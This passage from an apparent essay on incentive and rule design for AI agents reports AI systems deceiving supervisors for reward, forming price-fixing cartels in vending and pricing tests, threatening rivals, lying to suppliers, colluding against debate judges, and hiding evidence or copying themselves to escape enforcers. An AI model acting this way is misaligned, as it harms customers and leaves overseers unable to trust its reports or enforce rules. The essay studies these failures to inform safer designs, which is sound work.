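| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version also responded much more strongly than the early one in a second test, which gave it an incentive to falsify reports. Højmark and colleagues caution that their results on training come from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks, and that teaching a model false beliefs may change it in other ways. The rise was weaker in some coding tests than in others.

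The late version is in one sense an ideal agent for a mechanism designer. Changing what it believed about rewards moved its rate of promise-breaking by 78 percentage points, compared with 16 for the early version. Bergemann and colleagues' reward schemes need agents that respond in this way. But training that makes a model more responsive to rewards can also make it less aligned. The same result means that the late version will deceive its supervisor if it thinks deception scores well, even when it knows that its developers want honesty.

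A designer could accept this and try to reward only good behaviour. The rewards would then have to be right in every situation, even unforeseen ones, because the agent has no other reason to behave well. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker's behaviour is unpredictable where there is no grader, and that it might try to take control of the reward process. It may also want approval only as a means to another end, such as avoiding changes to its goals. It then has no reason to keep pleasing graders who can no longer affect it.

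Incentives can work without this kind of misalignment. The shopping agent responds to a fee because it cares about its user's money, and an aligned agent would do the same. But rules that work only on agents like this don't protect against misaligned agents. If the designer doesn't know what a misaligned agent wants, the offer most likely to work is something useful for almost any goal, such as money, computing time or wider permissions. These would also make the agent more dangerous if it later stopped following the rules.

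## Whether agents that are meant to compete will collude

Many schemes for getting good results from selfish agents rely on rivalry. Bidders in a VCG auction must not make side deals, a doctor's AI advisers must try to win her away from each other, and a debater must attack its opponent's mistakes. These schemes need agents that respond to rewards, but such agents have a reason to collude whenever that brings them more reward than competing.

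### When a price agreement can last

Suppose three AI agents sell the same product on one website, and each pays 10 credits a unit. Customers buy a total of 30 units a day from whichever agent is cheapest, at any price up to 14 credits. Agents tied for the lowest price split the sales equally. If the agents trade for only one day, each can gain by undercutting the others, and the price falls to about 10. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

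If all three charge 14 instead, they earn 120 credits a day in total, or 40 each. An agent that drops its price to 13.99 takes every customer and earns almost 120 that day. But if the others respond by charging 10 from the next day on, nobody earns anything after that, and the first agent has given up 40 credits a day for a single gain of almost 80.

Whether cheating pays depends on how much the agent cares about later profits. Write δ (delta) for the weight it gives to a credit earned tomorrow compared with one earned today. The weight is below 1 if the agent is impatient or if the market might close. Keeping to the agreement is worth

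40 + 40δ + 40δ² + … = 40/(1 − δ),

and cheating is worth about 120, so the agreement can hold if δ is at least 2/3. For n sellers with a joint profit of Π a day, the condition is

(Π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ Π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two sellers need a weight of 1/2, three need 2/3 and eight need 7/8. A larger cartel is harder to sustain because each member gets a smaller share, while a seller that undercuts the others can still take the whole market for a day. The threat of a price war is credible because once the others charge 10, no agent gains by charging more. The agents can collude without a contract, and possibly without communicating.

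Cheating is more attractive when the others are slow to notice it. If they take k days, the cheat earns Π on each of those days, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. With a two-day delay, three sellers need a weight of about 0.82 instead of 0.67.

Software can check and change prices all day, so punishment can come quickly. An agent that values profits a year from now at 95% of today's has a daily weight of about 0.99986. The formula implies that about 7,000 such agents could keep up a cartel if they all saw every price each day. But it only shows that a cartel is one possible equilibrium. Charging 10 every day is another, and thousands of agents would have to settle on the same high price and trust one another to stick to it.

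### Drexler's case for many different systems

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks designers can make that trust very hard to achieve. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people could get reliable answers from superintelligent systems without trusting any one of them, by having them check each other. He defended the idea in 2022 against researchers who thought that several such systems would "inevitably collude and act as one", and restated it in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

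In Drexler's arrangement, some AI models compete to propose plans and others criticise them. People choose a plan with advice from other competing systems. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps while other systems monitor budgets, deadlines and compliance with the law. Drexler lists six conditions that affect collusion, and he argues that the choices that hinder it are often good engineering anyway.

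| Condition | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Practical design |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of agents** | Few | Many | Several systems propose competing answers |
| **Effect of a defector** | Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it | Many critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
| **Similarity** | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Proposers and critics with opposed goals |
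| **Communication** | Any two agents can talk | Few, narrow channels | Links only where the work needs them |
| **Rounds** | Repeated, with visible actions | Single, with little visible | A fixed model that doesn't remember earlier questions |
| **Shared knowledge** | All agents know the situation | They don't | Training on task-relevant information only |

The pricing formula shows why memory matters so much. A model that remembers nothing from earlier questions can't punish a partner for what it did last time, so threats of future punishment don't work. The weight on future profits is then effectively 0, and even a cartel of two fails.

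Extra critics help only if they decide independently, since copies that always decide alike are no better than one critic. Drexler therefore relies heavily on variety, and wrote in a reply to objections that "intentional diversity can almost guarantee failures of AI-to-AI alignment". In other words, if it is hard to give one AI system the same goals as people, it should be easy to build AI systems with different goals from one another.

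He claims only that some practical arrangements prevent collusion, so one that fails doesn't refute him. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks collusion is inevitable. A developer still has to judge how likely a particular arrangement is to work, and some of the conditions are hard to meet because agents that do business over the internet need memory and open communication, and most language models learn from much the same text. The plan suits systems that answer one question at a time much better than an agent that runs a shop.

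### Agents that can read or predict each other

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, replied that if 20 systems far cleverer than people could all do better by cooperating, people would be arrogant to think they could prevent that cooperation. The systems wouldn't need a history together, because each could model how the others think and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return.

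In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied an exact version of this idea, in which each player in a game submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

In the original booking game, two assistants get 3 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both grab every table. If only one grabs, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If each player submits a program that holds back when the other program is identical and grabs otherwise, both get 3. A player that submits anything else will face a program that grabs, and will get at most 1. The programs therefore cooperate even though they play only once and can't punish each other later.

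One extra space in either program would break this, but later designs tolerate such differences. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld described a program that cooperates outright with some small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it, and does the same. When two such programs meet, the 5% chance ensures that the chain of simulations eventually ends in cooperation, so both hold back and get 3. A program that always grabs would average 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 against it.

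Current AI agents are a long way from this. They usually can't see one another's weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and even developers can't reliably predict what a model will do by inspecting its weights. An agent would also have to verify that the other agent is actually running the program it has shown.

Copies of a model can collude more easily, because each can predict the others by considering what it would do itself. If they share a goal, none has any reason to betray another. Drexler accepts that copies need special care. He would sometimes treat them as a single source of information, and would use different models where one system has to check another. He also suggests denying copies a shared clock, so they can't time their actions together, and limiting their communication, so they can't form plans that depend on new shared information.

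People also disagree about whether opposed goals would prevent agents from colluding. Two debaters that get 1 for a win and 0 for a loss have nothing to offer each other within the debate. But if both also want control of a computing cluster, and could seize it by deceiving the judge together, they have a common interest. Even if only one of them could end up with the cluster, a 50% chance of getting it is better than no chance. Yudkowsky thinks that goals would have to be almost exactly opposite to rule out such deals, and that developers can't shape goals that precisely. He also expects AI systems to exclude humans from the deals, and he considers it dangerous to build systems that spy on one another, because spying requires them to think about minds and deception.

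He accepts that designers might keep fairly weak systems from cooperating, but asks what those systems could do before someone builds stronger ones. Drexler would use them to design and test defences, so that the world would be ready for a stronger system when it arrived.

A middle view is that large and varied groups can resist collusion if someone designs them carefully, but an unrestricted game between two players can't. Debate is such a game, and on this view collusion in it becomes almost certain as the debaters approach superintelligence. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a solver and a critic from the same Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and the two stayed opposed. But the rewards set them against each other, and neither was close to superintelligent. A designer who takes the middle view would also favour tasks in which AI can affect only the speed of the work. For example, an AI system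 could suggest where to look for a proof while ordinary software checks every step. A colluding system could then slow the search but couldn't get a false proof past the checker.

### Price fixing in experiments

Economists found collusion in much simpler software before they tested language models. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that pricing programs using Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning, learned to charge more than the competitive price in simulated markets and to punish rivals that undercut them. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 also reached high prices, and that small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected those prices considerably.

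In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic put between three and eight agents into a Bertrand pricing game. Each agent paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see a public board of listings, and they matched one another's prices to the penny. Identical prices don't prove collusion, because fierce competition would also bring every seller to roughly the same price, just above 10. Collusion would keep prices further above cost, but Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion without saying how far above cost the prices stayed. The result with the private channel is clearer, because the agents wrote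 down what they were doing.

### Cartels among vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena is a longer test. Each agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, in the same location as its rivals' machines. It has to find suppliers, negotiate with them and set prices, and it can email the other agents. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 says that training the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting hostile agents inadvertently contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the cartels, lies and threats then disappeared.

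Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a report by the company that runs the test, found that cartels had become less common and lies about refunds had stopped, but Opus 4.8 still fixed prices in some runs. In one, it considered whether anyone might report it for collusion, decided that the rules didn't forbid it, and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. It also often threatened rivals with a price war if they broke an agreement. When it declined to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons. If that interpretation is right, penalties might deter Opus 4.8, but it might collude when it expects no penalty.

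The new model was also worse at business. In the single-player version of the test, it finished with $2,992 at its highest reasoning setting, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and accepted prices about twice as high. The change in training was not the only difference. Andon Labs suspects that the model's long reasoning filled its limited memory too quickly, and the model earned $5,787 at a lower reasoning setting. Still, Anthropic attributes at least part of the drop in performance to weaker bargaining and less resistance to scams. This gives developers a commercial reason to restore the kind of training that contributed to the misconduct.

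Later models show no steady trend. The table combines results from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Competing models | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, and GPT-5.5 never did |
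| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Models coordinated prices but broke truces: Opus 5 broke 11, GPT-5.6 Sol 2 and Kimi K3 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | No collusion, but all three deceived suppliers |

In other business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But the share of its emails in which it tried to coordinate was also more than double that of Opus 4.8. In one run, Fable 5 called price fixing unethical and illegal, "even in a simulation", and later considered presenting it as "market stabilization".

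The broken truces fit the theory fairly well. A run ends after one simulated year, so the threat of a price war weakens as the end approaches, and an agent that looks ahead may cheat well before then. Some agents cheated almost immediately. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

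The lack of collusion in September 2026 is encouraging, but there were only four games. If three models collude in a third of their games on average, they will still play four games without colluding about 20% of the time. GPT-6 Sol made the most money in those games, an average of $10,530, without a cartel, though it did keep goods it hadn't paid for.

These models also often recognise that they are in a simulation. Some used this to excuse their behaviour, so they might collude less when it would cost real customers money. But they might equally collude more when real money is at stake, or hide it better.

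### Ending collusion once it has begun

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested whether collusion stops when its original cause goes away. Two agents had to verify each other's work under a rule they couldn't satisfy, while a reward encouraged them to accept the work anyway. Once a pair began approving unverified work, Cahyono saved its history and continued the run from that point under different conditions. The agents ran on GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

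Some pairs kept approving unverified work even after learning that the reward had stopped, and a penalty had no significant effect. This is a problem for a designer trying to break up a cartel by changing the payoffs. An agent that cared only about its reward would have had no reason to continue without one, and a penalty should have stopped it.

When one member of a colluding pair was replaced and there was no reward, the newcomer never approved unverified work, but the remaining colluder sometimes still did. With the reward, the pair began to collude again, even when the newcomer was a different model. Using different models is therefore not enough to prevent collusion if they all respond to the same reward. This is consistent with Drexler's view that the agents' goals should differ too, and it shows that a designer can't get that variety just by buying models from several companies.

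Memory mattered as much as he expected. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion in every case, but agents that kept part of their memory often continued to collude. Repairing the channel that had made honest verification impossible also ended the collusion, and the agents then rejected faulty work as reliably as agents that had never colluded.

Unwanted coordination also happens outside simulated markets. Anderson reviews incidents in 2026 in which agents that were supposed to work independently coordinated without permission, sometimes in real attacks on other organisations' systems. OpenAI believes one important cause was training agents to take direction from other agents, which made them more willing to defer to their peers. Developers will probably do more of this training, because they want agents that can divide up large jobs. They also want agents that can bargain, and training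 for that contributed to the misconduct in the vending tests. They therefore have to teach both skills without encouraging either kind of misconduct.

### From current agents to far more capable ones

Current agents can collude without being told to, and some do it even after recognising that it is wrong. But models differ greatly in whether they collude, and the agreements they reach often collapse. A designer therefore can't assume that competing agents will act independently, but may be able to choose models and conditions that make collusion less likely.

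These experiments give little support to either Drexler or Yudkowsky. The pricing and vending agents were few, could see one another's prices and met repeatedly. Drexler expects all three conditions to make collusion easier. A fair test of his plan would use many different models with opposed goals, no memory and narrow communication channels, and would offer them a large reward for deceiving the designer together. Yudkowsky's argument is about agents that can predict each other well enough to cooperate without trust, and an agent that breaks 11 truces does not yet cooperate that way.

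More capable agents could make agreements to collude more stable, because an agent that understands its partners better can choose the ones that will keep to them. They could also be harder to test. If they can recognise a trial and expect people to break up any cartel they find, their best plan is to compete honestly until the trial ends.

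## What the rules cannot see

Even agents that respond to incentives and never collude can break a rule without penalty if nobody can detect it. A rule can reward or fine only what people can describe beforehand and check afterwards. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what everyone must do in every possible situation. An incomplete contract doesn't distinguish between some situations in which different actions would be right.

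Most contracts are incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People leave such gaps because they can't think of everything, because drafting takes time, or because a court couldn't establish what happened.

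### Careless work on a shared project

Suppose two firms' AI agents write a piece of software together and share its value equally. The contract imposes a heavy fine on an agent that delivers nothing, so both deliver something. But nobody enforcing the contract can tell whether an agent worked carefully or carelessly. Each agent that works carefully gives up 4 points and adds 6 to the software's value. A careless agent gives up nothing, and if both are careless, the software is worth 10.

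| | Second is careful | Second is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **First is careful** | 7, 7 | 4, 8 |
| **First is careless** | 8, 4 | 5, 5 |

A careful agent gives up 4 points and gets back only 3, half of the 6 it adds, so it is 1 point better off being careless, whatever the other agent does. Both are therefore careless and get 5 points each, although they would have got 7 each if both had been careful. The contract has stopped open defection but left a smaller prisoner's dilemma among the actions it allows.

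Economists call this moral hazard, which arises when an action is costly to take and others can't fully observe it. Dividing the value differently doesn't help, because each agent needs at least two-thirds of the extra value to cover its costs, and two agents can't both have two-thirds. The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version in 1982. If effort is hidden and a team has to share out exactly what it earns, no way of sharing will generally produce the best effort. The experiments in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) start from this result.

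There are ways around this if someone can observe a little more. For example, if the firms can measure the value of the finished software, they could take 3 points from each agent whenever that value is below 22, the amount two careful agents produce. An agent that is careless while its partner is careful then gets 5, less than the 7 it would get by being careful. The penalties have to go to an outsider, because otherwise the team would again be sharing everything it earned. A bad equilibrium also remains, in which both agents are careless and get 2 each after the penalty.

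As with the booking fee, a larger fine can make up for unreliable inspection. If an inspector catches only 1% of careless work but never accuses a careful agent, a fine of more than 100 points is enough, provided the agent can pay it.

Neither remedy works if careful and careless agents pass the same tests and the flaws appear only years later. Any fine then falls on both kinds of agent or on neither, so a larger fine doesn't help.

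### The theorem

In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) try to turn this into a general limit on what rules can achieve. They group the possible states of the world into cells, each made up of states that the rules can't tell apart. A cell is "incontractible" if no single combination of actions is best in every state it contains.

For example, suppose some clients need software quickly and others need it to be secure. The agents know which kind of client they have, but the rules can't depend on it. A rule that demands either speed or security will therefore be wrong for some clients.

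This doesn't yet prove that anything will go wrong, because the rules could leave the choice to the agents, who might happen to want what each client needs. Huang and colleagues therefore add a stronger condition, strict incontractibility. It holds if, under any set of rules, there is some chance of a state in which none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium.

Write W\*(ω) for the highest total payoff that is possible in state ω, and W(M, ω) for the highest total in any equilibrium under the rules M. The cooperation gap is the average difference between them:

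Δ(M) = average over all states of [W\*(ω) − W(M, ω)].

The theorem is that under strict incontractibility, Δ(M) is above zero for every M. By assumption, any set of rules has some chance of facing a state in which no best outcome is an equilibrium. In that state, even the best equilibrium has a total below W\*(ω). In every other state, the equilibrium total is at most W\*(ω), because that is the maximum. The difference is therefore never negative and sometimes positive, so its average, Δ(M), is positive.

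Huang and colleagues also prove that the gap is at least the probability of the rarest state multiplied by the smallest possible shortfall from the best outcome. If the rarest state has a 1% chance and the smallest shortfall is 2 points, the guaranteed gap is only 0.02 points. The real gap could be much larger, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

### How much the theorem assumes

The proof is short because the condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. The condition is that under any rules, the best outcome will sometimes fail to be an equilibrium, and the conclusion is that selfish agents will sometimes miss the best outcome. The full proof doesn't use the cells, which only help explain why someone might expect the condition to hold.

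Most of the substance is therefore in two cases where Huang and colleagues prove that the condition holds. In the first, defection leaves no evidence. If a careless agent leaves the same record as a careful one, it receives the same bonus or fine, τ. With a careful partner, a careless agent gets 8 + τ and a careful one gets 7 + τ, so τ doesn't affect the choice. In the second, incentives are limited. If an agent can gain 10 points by defecting and the rules can change its payoff by at most 5, it will defect even if everyone can see it.

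Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition fails if the rules can cover everything, or if payments are unlimited and can depend on the right outcome. They think such situations are unrealistic, and say in their abstract that no "realistic" mechanism can remove the loss. The abstract listed by the machine-learning conference ICML for *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* uses "common" instead. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that no mechanism can close the gap when contracts are incomplete, but incompleteness alone doesn't establish that.

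The theorem is also consistent with the result of Bergemann and colleagues that large enough rewards can implement any rule the agents are able to carry out. The rewards in that result depend on the agents' actions and the true state of the world, so the designer has to observe both. Huang and colleagues study hidden actions and hidden states, where even an infinite penalty for careless work is useless to a designer who can't recognise careless work.

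An older objection, made by Maskin and Jean Tirole in 1999, is that parties can get around incomplete descriptions if they can predict their payoffs and commit never to renegotiate. The rules can then rely on what the parties report. In the software example, a designer could ask each agent separately whether the client needs speed or security, and heavily fine both if their answers differ. Honest answers would be an equilibrium, but so would both agents giving the same false answer.

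Huang and colleagues reply that other economists have disputed these assumptions, particularly the commitment never to renegotiate. That is reasonable for human firms, but AI agents may often know far more about a situation than the people who write their rules, so a designer should at least try asking the agents before concluding that the rules can't depend on what they know.

### Changing the agents instead of the rules

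Huang and colleagues propose prosocial agents as the remedy. A prosocial agent maximises its own payoff plus λ (lambda) times the total payoff of all the agents, where λ is above zero. In the software project, careful work lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 point and raises the total by 2. A prosocial agent will therefore work carefully if 2λ is more than 1, so λ must be above 0.5. Two such agents get 7 points each instead of 5, even though no rule covers effort.

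They prove that, in social dilemmas, the best outcome becomes an equilibrium if λ is large enough and the agents know which state they are in. If the best outcome is already an equilibrium, it remains one when the agents are prosocial, since an agent that changed its strategy would raise neither its own payoff nor the total. But worse equilibria can remain too. For example, if two prosocial agents both use a clumsy file format and mixing formats would be worse, neither can improve the outcome by switching alone.

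The total also includes only the agents in the game. Three sellers that cared about one another's profits would stick to a cartel more reliably, at the expense of their customers, who are not included in the total.

### Hidden effort in 27,000 games

To test the theory, Huang and colleagues used five models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. For each model, they took 30 prisoner's dilemma stories and 30 stag hunt stories from the collection by Cobben and colleagues. In one version of each game, the agents chose only whether to cooperate. In the other, they also chose between high and low effort, which no contract could mention or detect. With repetitions, this came to 27,000 one-shot games.

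Some agents played without a contract. Others negotiated for up to five turns and reached an agreement that nobody enforced. In a third setting, a separate model turned the agreement into a program that could fine the agents, move points between them or override their choice to defect. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, some to maximise the group's, and some had neither instruction.

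The next table shows how often, on average, a pair reached the highest possible total in the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort. Huang and colleagues call this percentage "efficiency".

| Contract | Selfish agents | No instruction | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Agreed but not enforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Agreed and enforced | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

Under enforced contracts, prosocial agents did about 60 percentage points better than selfish ones. Without hidden effort, the difference was only 16 points, which could easily be chance. The selfish agents cooperated in the visible part of the game in 82% of cases, but often with low effort. Results in the stag hunt were similar, with 32.1% for selfish agents and 97.7% for prosocial ones under enforced contracts.

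These percentages exaggerate how much welfare the rules failed to secure, because a pair that narrowly misses the best total counts as a complete failure. Under Huang and colleagues' payoff formula, two cooperating agents could get 10 each with high effort and 6 each with low effort. If only one makes a high effort, it gets 7 and the other gets 12. Without a contract, the equilibrium is for both to defect openly with high effort, which gives them −2 each.

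Once a rule prevents open defection, one agent works hard in the best equilibrium while the other does little. Their total is 19, compared with a maximum of 20 and a total of −4 without the rule. The pair still counts as a failure, even though the rule produces 23 of the 24 points of possible improvement.

Under enforced contracts, the selfish models earned 63% as much in the prisoner's dilemma as prosocial agents earned without a contract, and 87% as much in the stag hunt. Some still defected openly, and in some pairs both models made a low effort. Much of the loss therefore probably came from weak contracts and poor coordination, which better rules might have prevented.

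Huang and colleagues estimated λ for the models without instructions, using simple games without contracts. It was at or near zero for four of the five models, and they concluded that these models aren't prosocial by default. Yet once the models had made an agreement, pairs reached the best total almost nine times out of ten, whether or not anyone enforced it. The agreement couldn't mention effort, but the models made a high effort anyway. They may have just been obedient, since a sample prompt with an unenforced agreement tells the model to honour its commitment. Either way, the gap in the contract did little harm because the agents didn't try to exploit it.

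### Fishing under bad rules

In the longer experiment, five agents shared a lake that held 100 tons of fish. Each month they decided how much to catch, and the remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tons. The group could take 50 tons a month for a year, 600 tons in total, without depleting the stock. If the stock fell below 5 tons, fishing ended for good. In a second version, the fish multiplied by either 1.5 or 2.5 each month, and the agents couldn't know which in advance. Huang and colleagues ran 900 of these simulations and varied the number of prosocial agents from none to five.

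Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons on average and made the lake last about four months longer. Unenforced agreements added about 30 tons. Compared with no contract, enforced contracts reduced the catch by about 28 tons when the growth rate was fixed and had no clear effect when it varied.

The agents wrote rules that were too cautious. One group of GPT-4o agents limited each member to 1.5 tons a month until the stock recovered to 75 tons, and took away two months' catch from anyone who exceeded the limit. With a fixed growth rate and only selfish agents, enforced contracts made the lake last 8.3 months instead of 6.2, but cut the groups' catch from 84% to 65% of what they could have caught sustainably. When a contract was provably wasteful, the agents renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds.

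The agents could have written the ideal rule, because the growth rate was known and every catch was visible, but they didn't. Incomplete contracts therefore don't explain this failure. Strongly enforcing a badly chosen rule can do more harm than leaving the agents alone. Mechanism design theorems leave out this practical problem, since they usually assume that someone has already found the right rule.

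Huang and colleagues also tested whether a rule needs enforcement to have an effect. They gave Grok 4.1 Fast the same fixed agreements and changed only what it believed about enforcement. In the one-shot games, it broke the agreement 4% of the time when it expected enforcement and 27% of the time when it didn't. In the fishing simulation, the figures were 51% and 85%. These are preliminary results from one model, but they suggest that an agreement can restrain an agent much less when the agent doesn't expect it to be enforced.

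### What the prosocial prompt proves

Researchers made the fishing agents prosocial with a few sentences in the prompt. If an agent caught 10 fish and the others caught 40, the prosocial prompt gave its reward as 50, and the selfish prompt gave it as 10. The experiments therefore show what happens when agents pursue the group's total, but not whether developers can reliably give an agent that goal or whether it would keep the goal when another brought a higher reward. Huang and colleagues suggest that future work build prosociality into a model's weights.

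They also warn that a single selfish agent can make cooperation collapse while gaining more than everyone else. In the software project, a careless agent gets 8 points while its careful partner gets 4. Prosocial agents therefore need a way to recognise each other, and Huang and colleagues suggest that they could inspect one another's code. That might be easy when an agent's goals are written in its prompt, but goals that come from training would have to be read from the model's weights. A developer who could do that would already have solved a large part of the alignment problem.

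They conclude that agents need both good rules and prosocial goals. Some of the same researchers make the case for rules in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, where Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that individually aligned agents can still produce unsafe results when they share limited resources.

### A reward function is a contract too

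Training better agents doesn't avoid the problem of incomplete contracts. In reinforcement learning, developers write a reward function, which scores what a system does in each situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function is like a contract and has gaps for much the same reasons. Developers can't foresee every situation, engineering takes time, and nobody knows how to teach a system some of the things people care about. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, it learned to go in circles hitting targets for points and never finish the race.

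Economists have found that in such cases, stronger incentives can make things worse. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, teachers may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can be better. Likewise, rewarding the two software agents for each feature they finish would give them even less reason to be careful. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a self-driving car, which may need a weaker reward for speed if developers can't reliably reward consideration for other drivers. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) also applies this theory to AI alignment.

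If the parallel holds, a designer who writes rules for many agents faces the same specification problem as a developer who trains one. Both have to say what they want in situations they haven't imagined, using only things they can measure. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work as mostly a conceptual framework, which is fair. Their work shows that the two problems have similar causes, but it doesn't prove that they are equally hard.

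Rules can be easier to write than a reward function, because a reward function has to guide everything a system does, while a rule can just forbid something. The restaurant platform could limit each assistant to one table without knowing what makes a good dinner. The theorem of Huang and colleagues is about reaching the best outcome, and safety may require much less. Even if no action is best in every state of a cell, one cautious action may be acceptable in all of them. An agent that can't tell whether a client wants a risky feature can leave it out. This makes the agent less useful, but it may prevent a disaster that nobody had thought to describe. A ban doesn't help against hidden actions, because someone still has to notice when an agent breaks it.

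In another respect, writing rules is harder than designing a training reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that human workers arrive with their own goals, whereas a developer sets an AI system's goal and in principle shares it. A training reward is meant to create the right goal, but rules for misaligned agents have to work against goals the agents already have, which gives them a reason to search for gaps. A system that has learned from a flawed reward also has a reason to resist corrections, though, so the difference isn't absolute.

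One classic solution to incomplete contracts is to sell the business to the worker, who then keeps all the profit and has a strong incentive to work well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say the equivalent for an AI system would be to give it people's true goals. That would be alignment itself, so it can't be a way around alignment.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield base their main proposal on how people fill gaps in contracts. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she understands that the contract has implied terms, which come from law and custom. A robot whose reward counts only boxes will knock it over. The two researchers think aligned AI will need the worker's ability to work out what a community would condemn.

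Models that have learned from human writing probably already understand a good deal about implied terms. The models that made a high effort under agreements that couldn't mention effort may have been acting on one. But understanding an implied term doesn't make an agent respect it. A considerate worker avoids the vase because she would feel bad about breaking it, and rules can't give that motive to an agent that lacks it. A selfish worker avoids it because she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job. That threat works only if somebody finds the broken pieces, knows who is responsible and can punish her.

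## Who enforces the rules

A threat of punishment deters a selfish agent only if the agent expects to lose more by breaking a rule than it gains. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, write this condition as

pS ≥ Δπ,

where Δπ is the gain from breaking the rule, p is the chance that the offence leads to a penalty, and S is the size of the penalty. Suppose an agent can gain 40 credits by joining a cartel, and the enforcer catches a quarter of offenders. A fine of 200 credits costs an offender 50 on average, so the agent stays out. The lowest fine that works is 160.

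The agent may be able to lower its chance of being fined. Suppose it can spend 15 credits to hide the evidence, which lowers the chance from 25% to 10%. Breaking the rule now costs 15 + 0.1 × 200 = 35 credits on average, less than the gain of 40, so the fine would have to rise from 200 to 250 to cancel the gain. If the same 15 credits lowered the chance to 1%, the fine would have to rise to 2,500. Larger fines also give the agent more reason to hide the evidence. Cutting the chance from 25% to 10% saves it 30 credits in fines on average when the fine is 200, but 375 when the fine is 2,500.

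The agent must also have something to lose. An agent with 100 credits can't pay a fine of 2,500, so the enforcer would have to catch at least 40% of offenders instead. If the agent can start again under a new name, it risks even less, and if it doesn't care about credits, no fine will deter it. The enforcer could threaten to shut it down, but this deters the agent only if it still needs to do something after the offence.

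Some agents may escape punishment after the enforcer catches them, for example by copying themselves to a computer it doesn't control. If nine out of ten caught offenders escape, a fine of 200 works like a fine of 20 that is always collected. The offence itself can also provide the means of escape, as when an agent steals the enforcer's passwords and may then be able to cancel its own fine, however large.

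### Sandboxed markets

Confining the agents would make escape harder. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. It classifies such economies by whether someone planned them and by how permeable they are, meaning how much events inside can affect the human economy and vice versa. Tomašev and colleagues expect a large, permeable one to emerge by accident unless people intervene, and they worry that a crash among the agents could then spread to the human economy. They cite as a precedent the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that researchers mostly blame on automated trading.

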